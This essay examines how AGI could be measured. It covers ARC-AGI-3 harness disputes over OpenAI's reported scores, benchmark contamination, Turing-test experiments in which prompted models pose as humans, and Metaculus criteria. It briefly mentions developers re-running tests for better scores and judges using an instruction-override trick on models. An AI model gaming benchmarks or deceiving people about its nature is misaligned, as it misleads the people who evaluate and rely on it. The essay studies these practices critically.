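With the standard harness, more reasoning made the runs better and cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. It made hardly any difference with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Every run in the table cost more than $10,000, the limit ARC Prize sets for a single run in its testing policy. If efficiency were measured in money instead of moves, people would still be well ahead. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while the human testers, who got through about nine games in a paid session, cost at most $21 per game, including a $5 bonus for each game they solved.

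In its launch announcement, OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played with the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but didn't mention that Sol's was different. Many news outlets repeated the comparison, including TNW, which later corrected it. With the same harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

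Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the Astra score just before publication, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the later one is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to a better run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. In this case, choosing the best level of effort raised the score by about one point, compared with 37 points from choosing the adapter.

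### Which harness gives the right test

ARC Prize used a plain harness to make comparisons between companies fairer and to keep the skill of harness writers out of the score. It illustrates the second concern with a harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games. With that harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. The foundation nevertheless concludes that the benefits of such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

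The case for the adapter is that the plain harness handicapped the models. OpenAI's staff were puzzled when Sol scored 7.8%, because it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and could finish a Pokémon game. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Before this came out, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had called the 7.8% scandalous, which was a reasonable reaction to the number, though the harness was partly at fault.

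People would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize wants people and machines to take the test in the same way, and the human testers could remember their earlier reasoning. By that standard, the adapter is the fairer of the two harnesses.

François Chollet, who designed the test, has accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He admits that companies will then use different settings, but thinks this is acceptable if they report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

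The adapter's result is more relevant to Brockman's claim, because he was talking about what machines can do, and a model combined with memory software is still a machine. But that score measures both together, so the standard result may be a better guide for a developer who wants to build other software around the model.

The choice between an adapter and the standard harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost tied, at 100% and 97.5%. With the standard harness, they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat both with 81.2%.

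A good harness can even make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's competition that ran a compressed open model on one graphics card with no internet connection. The harness had the model test hypotheses with a few moves at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Astra played different games, and it would be hard to argue from these figures that the compressed model was more intelligent than Astra.

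### Three versions of the test

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in its series, and machines got through each version faster than the one before.

| Version | Task | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 20% for the winner of the 2020 competition | 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024; 98.5% for Astra |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with more steps of reasoning | 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition | 95.0% for Astra; 91.25% for the winner of the 2026 competition |
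| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | Below 1% for every leading model | 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra |

For years, making language models bigger hardly helped with ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, which reasoned at length before answering, reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Yet the o3 that OpenAI released publicly scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. The pattern repeated faster on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers tests from spring 2026, reports that the better of the two models scored 0.43%. Astra's scores came out in early September.

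The foundation says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. Following Chollet, it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, failing the test is stronger evidence against AGI than passing is for it. If the harness is fair, a machine that cannot learn something ordinary people pick up in ten minutes does not meet the definition, but a machine that can may still fail to learn something else. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got one. It added that the games are narrow in format and predictable, with fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

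That is a sound reason for caution, and the foundation gave the warning before it knew the result. But it had also encouraged the opposite reading by putting "AGI" in the test's name and describing its official leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence.

On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced the results of its yearly competition, in which entries must run offline and winners must publish their code. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Tufa Labs had the best result on ARC-AGI-3, 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. What the scores mean is a separate question from whether a tester may keep replacing tests that machines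 have passed.

### From a score to an ability

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. They were thinking of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Concluding from Astra's score that it has general intelligence requires three inferences: from the games it played to other games of the same kind, from those games to an ability, and from that ability to general intelligence. Each inference can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

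Generalizing from the tested games to other games is mainly a matter of statistics. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games and a single run for each setting. If a model's scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 40 points, chance in the selection of games could move its average by about 11 points either way. This hardly matters for a score of 99.9%, but it does matter when ranking two models that scored 63% and 70%.

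Inferring an ability from a score is harder to justify. The foundation says that the games require exploring, modelling how things work, setting goals, and planning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. A language model receives each grid as a list of numbers, and before it can plan, it has to recognise that some of those numbers form, say, a wall or a key. The foundation replies that perception cannot be the obstacle, because the same models solved games in the same format when given the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model write programs to extract information from its past observations, which may have helped it to perceive as well as to plan. If perception is the main obstacle, low scores are weaker evidence about a model's ability to learn than the foundation assumed.

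Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. That is higher than the 24% that won the competition a year earlier, and more than ten times o3's score. Few people would call such a small, specialised model generally intelligent, or even more intelligent than o3. A model can therefore score well on these puzzles without having general ability.

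In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticized the last step, to general intelligence. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms devoted to arbitrary categories until a door marked "Everything Else" leads him outside. Raji and her colleagues thought that researchers were treating benchmarks like that museum, taking ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to represent vision in general, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, to represent language understanding. They argued that no finite collection could represent such general abilities, and recommended tests for specific, clearly described purposes.

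They wrote before ChatGPT, about fixed collections that models could train on. ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of the faults they described, because its games are hidden and the player has to learn during the test. Their main objection still applies, and the foundation itself makes much the same point when it says that the games do not represent the real world.

In *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts systematically checked 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for such problems. Many were presented as tests of something like reasoning but didn't define it, or used a definition that other researchers dispute. About 27% relied on convenience samples, such as questions from existing exams. These can mislead, because a problem written for students without calculators will have manageable numbers, and a model that solves it may fail when the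 numbers are larger. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

ARC-AGI-3 meets these criteria better than most benchmarks. The foundation states what it is trying to measure, made the tasks for that purpose, and tested them on people. Its reliance on single runs is a weakness. But even a good test of how quickly a system learns small games only supports conclusions about that ability, so a claim that Astra is AGI needs evidence beyond its score.

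### When the model has practised

A high score means little if the model has seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and the simplest form is a test question that appears in the training data. ARC Prize tries to prevent it by hiding the tasks it uses for scoring and requiring companies not to keep any data from the test. It admits that tasks may still leak gradually, because it has to send them to the companies' computers.

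Keeping a benchmark's tasks hidden does not stop a developer from training for it indirectly. The developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The model has then practised the kinds of puzzles in the hidden test without seeing the exact ones, much like a student who prepares for an exam by working through every past paper.

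The best-documented case concerns Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are grids of numbers that human players see as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini, it sent only the numbers and did not mention ARC or the colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". It could hardly have guessed which colour each number stood for, so its training must have included a good deal of ARC material.

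This shows that the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar to Google's model, as they were meant to be. It does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or that Google had set out to beat the test, since the public puzzles and discussions of them are all over the internet. The earlier o3 result has a similar problem. ARC Prize later reported that the version of o3 behind the record had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The rules allowed training on the public training puzzles, but an ordinary person taking the test has not practised on hundreds of them.

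For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones, but it has contradicted itself about which are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the public games easier, while the current testing policy calls them harder. Sol's scores with the foundation's harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, fit the report's description. The foundation checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the two sets, and that comparison is hard to interpret without knowing which set is harder to begin with.

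### The experimenter's regress

OpenAI thought that Sol was too capable to score 7.8%, so it looked for a fault in the test and found one. ARC Prize doubted that scores on its first two tests reflected general ability, and it also looked for a fault and found one. Both had evidence, but they probably would not have looked so hard if Sol's low score and Gemini's high one had matched their expectations.

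In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described this pattern in the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected these faint ripples in space with large aluminium bars. Others built detectors and found nothing. Weber could say that their detectors were not good enough, and they could say that his was picking up noise. To judge whether a detector was good, they needed to know the right answer, which they could only learn from a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

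Scientists usually avoid this problem because they already agree on what success looks like. Collins had also studied laboratories that built a type of powerful laser, and everyone could tell if a laser worked by checking whether it burned through things. Disputes like Weber's had no such agreed sign. Collins concluded that the evidence and the rules of method were not enough to end the dispute, and that scientists decided which experiments to trust partly on other grounds, such as the experimenter's reputation.

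If he is right, the social view has a strong argument about AGI. Someone who already believes that Astra is generally intelligent will consider the test with the adapter fair and blame the 62.7% on bad software. A sceptic will take a full score as a sign that the games were too narrow. A third person seems to need to know whether Astra is intelligent before deciding which test is valid.

The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied that scientists often have ways to check an experiment that do not depend on its result. Weber reported signals that had reached his detector and another laboratory's at the same moment, but because of a mistake about time zones, the two recordings were from times about four hours apart. Anyone could see that his method was flawed, whatever they believed about gravitational waves.

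Both discoveries about the ARC tests were of this kind. A sceptic about Sol can accept that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and an admirer of Gemini can accept that the model knew the colour code. So the regress does not make every argument about a test circular. It is a more serious problem when people argue from a particular ability to general intelligence, where they have no agreed sign of success comparable to a laser burning a hole.

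### What the history of thermometers suggests

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang examines a similar circular problem. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands steadily as it warms. To check this, someone would have to compare the mercury with the true temperature, which they could know only from a thermometer they already trusted. Chang asks how physicists nevertheless ended up with excellent thermometers.

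His answer is that they improved their measurements in stages, using the existing standard at each stage to build a better one that could then correct it. They began with the feeling of hot and cold. People trusted early instruments without a scale because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But the instruments soon showed that feelings can be wrong. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives only one reading.

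Investigators then looked for fixed points so that they could make a numerical scale. The temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel, but the steam above it was steadier. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures. He reasoned that thermometers of a reliable type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed much better, so he preferred air.

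None of this required a standard that was certain from the start, so defenders of the measurement view can use Chang's account to answer Collins. Tests of intelligence could begin with ordinary judgements of who is clever and gradually correct those judgements.

Tests of machine intelligence have, to some extent, been corrected as their flaws were found. Chess programs prompted one correction, and the ARC tests have also improved. The ARC designers found that brute-force search and mass practice could raise scores on the first two versions, so they made the third interactive and its hidden games less predictable. They later found that their test harness had given some models scores that were too low, and they began to report a second result. People who disagree about AGI can all accept these changes as improvements.

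Regnault's requirement is harder to meet. Astra scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests, OpenAI's own launch table gives Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Both benchmarks are supposed to reflect broad ability, yet the new model is a great leap by the first and almost no advance by the second. Krakauer and others found that benchmark scores correlate across large groups of models, so the benchmarks measure at least partly related things. Like early thermometers that could distinguish summer from winter but not one afternoon from the next, they can show large differences in ability but not small ones.

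Benchmarks also differ from thermometers in ways that better instruments would not change. Developers train models to do well on published tests, whereas publishing a thermometer's design does not change how water behaves. An accurate thermometer from 1850 is still accurate, but within a few years the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were no longer unfamiliar to models.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so machines start with low scores by design. A thermometer, by contrast, is not designed to make a particular object read cold. ARC's approach is a good way to find out what machines still cannot do, but it means that scores on successive versions are not on one scale. Nor would a score of 5% on ARC-AGI-4 show that machines had only 5% of human intelligence. To measure intelligence more as we measure temperature, testers would have to choose tasks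 without regard to which ones are hard for current models, then check whether independently designed tests rank the same systems in the same order.

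## Tests in which people are the judges

Physicists started with people's sense of hot and cold but now trust instruments over it. A test of intelligence could instead continue to rely on human judgement. In the best-known test of this kind, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Its inventor, the British mathematician Alan Turing, also suggested that intelligence itself depends partly on how observers react. If he was right, human judgement is more than a crude substitute for some better measurement, and the problem is to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions.

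### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator identify them. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposes this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss.

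The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, a contestant is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that always answered correctly at once would reveal that it was a machine, and Turing admitted the game might be unfair to machines for this reason. He thought a machine that played well would count as thinking, but that a thinking machine could still lose.

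Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. These figures were only a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, but people have often treated them as the pass mark. Turing also predicted that by then the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. This prediction could come true without any improvement in machines if people began to use the word "thinking" more loosely.

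### Intelligence as a response

In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people might disagree about the same machine because one had worked out the rules it followed. He described an experiment in which a weak chess player played either another person or someone mechanically following written instructions, and might find it hard to tell which.

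Most readers have taken Turing's 1950 game as an operational definition, on which a machine thinks if it behaves like something that thinks. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot disagrees in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020), pointing out that the game records whether the interrogator makes a mistake and does not measure the machine's behaviour. A test of behaviour alone could give the machine a set of tasks, without deception or a human rival.

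Proudfoot reads Turing as treating intelligence as a response-dependent concept, one that applies partly because of how suitable observers react. Colour may be another such concept, since on one theory a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. In Proudfoot's version for computers, a machine is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no limits on the topic.

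Proudfoot's reading fits Turing's 1948 remarks better than the usual one does. But once someone has specified the interrogators, the rules and the pass mark, it also supplies a procedure and a result, which is all an operational definition needs. The two readings differ over how to treat a verdict that seems wrong. The judges can simply be mistaken if intelligence is entirely in the machine, but if their response is part of what intelligence is, a critic has to explain why the judges were unsuitable or the conditions were not normal.

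Colour science shows how strict a standard based on people's responses can be. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination published its "standard observer", a table derived from colour matches that 17 people had made in controlled experiments. Such a table records how people see, but manufacturers can use it to check whether two batches of paint match, and a customer's private impression does not change the result.

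A comparable standard for intelligence would have to describe the judges and the conditions, and state how often the judges are wrong when the answer is already known. Bernardo Gonçalves, another Turing scholar, objects that such a standard is subjective and would reward a machine built only to deceive. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022) that a judgement can be objective in the sense of free from personal bias. The game hides the machine's appearance, and because the judge questions both contestants, a tendency to see minds everywhere should affect both conversations equally.

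Judging machines still differs from judging colour, because people's expectations of machines change from one decade to the next, while their colour vision stays much the same. A panel of judges from 1966 would apply a different standard from one from 2026.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the fullest recent version of the game, with results first released in 2025. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human and gave a confidence level and a reason. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers recruited online. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The median game had only eight messages.

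Some models received minimal instructions saying that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check the judges, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 online workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real person.

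| AI system and instructions | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of its 254 games. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the human, so GPT-4.5 exceeded that standard. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

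Without the persona, online workers could not reliably distinguish either GPT-4.5 or Llama from people, but the students could. The students may have had an advantage because they shared a campus and its slang with the human contestants. Anyone writing a wager on a Turing test therefore has to specify the judges as well as the score.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most commonly based their verdicts on style, such as a typing error, and on the flow of the conversation. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. They also tended to be right when they cited a contestant's lack of knowledge, because the contestant who lacked it was usually the human.

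Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a contestant fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, which is not the same as intelligence. This is a problem for Proudfoot's formula, which requires the machine to *appear intelligent*, because interrogators report only which contestant appears human. In 1950, appearing human and appearing intelligent may have seemed close enough. Now a judge will probably decide that a contestant with expert knowledge of ten subjects is the machine. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude, a reason that has nothing to do with intelligence.

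### Changing the judges, the time and the instructions

Proudfoot is also a co-author of a study that reached the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. They set no time limit, and they also ran the original game between a man and a woman, because Turing had proposed it as the benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo fooled the interrogator in 1 of 37 games (3%), while the men did so in 21 of 37 (57%). Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide in the games with the machine, and about 24 in the games with a man and a woman.

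Temtsin and colleagues think that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. But their results may not conflict with Jones and Bergen's, because the two experiments also used different models and instructions. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, which was an old model by 2026, and told it to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen's GPT-4o, which had no persona, also did badly in five-minute tests.

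Llama is the only language model that Jones and Bergen tested at both conversation lengths. Its score among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that more time would expose these models is therefore weak, though 15-minute conversations can't rule out that possibility. The persona made a much bigger difference, adding 34 points to GPT-4.5's score with the online workers and 41 with the students.

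A Finnish experiment in May 2026 allowed more time and used no persona written by the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answers. The games were in Finnish, had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They had registered a prediction that the judges would spot the machine, because models learn from much less Finnish than English. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

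The model passed under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is seriously flawed because it makes a smaller study easier to pass. With only 36 games, judges whose true accuracy was 60% would usually fail to produce a significant result. A better rule would state how close to 50% the judges' accuracy has to be and require enough games to show it.

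The experiment also suggests which judging skills help. Finnish judges who relied on language did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Those who probed the known limitations of language models seemed to do better, although there were too few such attempts to be sure. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them. Neither team recruited AI experts as judges, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

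Expertise in the topic may also matter. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and facts correctly but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Machines also do better when the test is typed rather than spoken. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a spoken version, in which people correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. Nine AI models that judged the same set of recordings were right only 45% of the time on average, against 73% for people, so using them in place of human judges would have given very different verdicts. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and went beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours.

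### Lookup tables, charm and human failures

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that contains every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It could pass any test of that length, but the programmers who wrote the conversations would have done all the thinking. The machine is a conversational version of the giant table that scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

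Proudfoot answers with the phrase "in the actual world". Block concedes that his machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible". If an interrogator had just a million sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns would require 10^60 stored conversations, about ten billion for every atom in the Earth. No actual machine passes the test this way, so the example does not show that any verdict so far was wrong.

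But Block's case does show that most people care about how a machine produces its answers, and the rules of the game don't allow the interrogator to look. Anyone with a reason to care about the method in that case can raise the same question about a language model trained on millions of human conversations. A language model is not a lookup table, since it can answer questions that nobody has asked before, but more rounds of the game cannot show whether its method is good enough.

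A more practical objection is that judges are easily misled. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but it had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an excuse for its mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the youthful persona in recent tests works similarly. Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. That is true, but the human players weren't coached, and Jones and Bergen accept that these players might have done equally well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

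People also fail the test. Every time GPT-4.5 won, an interrogator took a real person for the machine. Nobody concludes that the person lacked intelligence, so losing should not count against machines either. Turing allowed for this by treating success as sufficient but not necessary, which means the test could support a claim to AGI but could never refute one.

### Ng's test of work

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of AI, proposed that judges instead assess how well a system does a job. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject does not know about beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then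 take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

Ng objects that the original game rewards the wrong skills. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, machines needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. In Ng's version, a machine has no reason to hide what it knows, which removes the unfairness that troubled Turing. Because the judge invents the task, developers have no published list of questions to tune a model to.

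Learning a job over several days would also expose the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found. The judge could use evidence other than a personal impression, such as how many callers' problems the machine solved. In these respects Ng's proposal is a clear improvement for finding out whether a machine can replace a remote worker.

Ng's test is not yet a fixed criterion, though, because he does not specify how many jobs a machine must do, how many judges there should be, or how good the professional is. Two judges could follow the rules and still reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one chose call-centre work and the other chose running a research project. Ng also says it is reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but one job tests only a small part of that. No model passed Epoch AI's trial on its own work, which shows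 how demanding such a judge can be.

Ng says openly that he thinks companies lower the standard for AGI to justify their claims, and that he would welcome a contest every system failed because it might prevent an investment bubble. These views don't make the test unfair, but they are a good reason to have several people with different expectations choose the jobs.

### What an opinion survey could show

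The simplest way to use people as judges is to ask them whether AGI exists. Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent once society perceives it that way. But Proudfoot points out that Turing called it "absurd" to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. In 1952 Turing also described what people now call the AI effect, remarking that when people see how a machine does something, they say they wouldn't call it thinking. He is therefore unlikely to have trusted them to recognise a thinking machine.

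Surveys are also very sensitive to wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Many forecasts from 2023 are now out of date, but wording could have a similar effect on a survey that asks whether "AGI" has arrived.

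People also give opinions on things they cannot check. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. The survey is useful for measuring public attitudes, but it is hardly evidence of whether AI systems are sentient.

If 90% of AI researchers agreed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, that would be good evidence of how researchers now use the term. It would also be evidence about Astra's abilities if the respondents had tested the model separately. If most of them had only read the same launch coverage, a thousand answers would be little better evidence of those abilities than one. Even on a response-dependent view, an ordinary poll would not settle whether Astra is AGI, because the respondents would not have examined the same evidence under the same conditions before hearing one another's opinions.

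A more useful survey would ask people who had all worked with the system which of a list of abilities it has, and then whether a system with those abilities would be AGI. The answers would show how much of the disagreement was about what the system can do and how much was only about what "AGI" means.

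## Criteria written in advance and what happens when they fall due

People who bet on AGI have to define it before anyone knows the result, so that the bet can be settled. They write down what a machine must do and by when, and the careful ones also name a judge. The oldest agreement discussed here dates from 2002, and machines have now come close enough to meeting the terms of several to show which kinds of wording can still settle a bet.

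### Four conditions from 2020

Metaculus is a website where people publish forecasts and get scores for their accuracy. In January 2020 Anthony (2020), a co-founder who posts there under a first name, opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To count as weakly general, a system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, the annual chatbot contest.
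2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The system's training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
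4. Learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all of this. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what is happening in the game. This requirement rules out four specialised programs wired together.

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, shared a list suggesting that the game was the only condition left to meet. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that the list credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, so the list does not satisfy the "unified" clause. It is also too generous on the individual conditions.

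| Condition | What systems have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 fooled judges in 5-minute tests, and GPT-5 in 15-minute ones | A test in the Loebner format |
| Winograd schemas | Specialised systems passed 90% by 2019; GPT-3 fell short in 2020 | Probably nothing, since today's general models are far stronger |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, and 600 was enough in 2016 | Proof that the training data included fewer than ten exams |
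| Montezuma's Revenge | No success on Mollick's list | A public trial within 100 hours of play |

The limit on SAT exams in training data was a sensible precaution against memorisation in 2020. But developers now train models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten exams, and rarely disclose what they used. A company could train a strong model without the exams to meet the criterion, but it would have no other reason to spend the money.

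The limit on playing time also works less well now. Anthony presumably wanted to test how quickly a system learns, and Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because random moves almost never earn a reward. But a language model may already have read a complete guide to the game. The condition restricts what the system can see while playing, but not what it may have read beforehand.

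The question is still unresolved, and the forecasts have hardly moved closer even though the machines have improved greatly. At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. By late October 2025, the estimate on Anthony's page had slipped to 17 October 2027, and in 2026 Metaculus gave it as 3 September 2027. Forecasters may have little doubt that a machine could meet the conditions soon, but to predict the date they also have to guess when someone will hold the right kind of Turing test.

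### A contest that no longer exists

That is hard to guess because the Loebner Prize has ended. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the format of the finals from archived web pages. Each of four judges held four 25-minute rounds, questioning one program and one person in each. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the contest, so anyone applying the condition today has to decide what would count as a faithful imitation of the contest.

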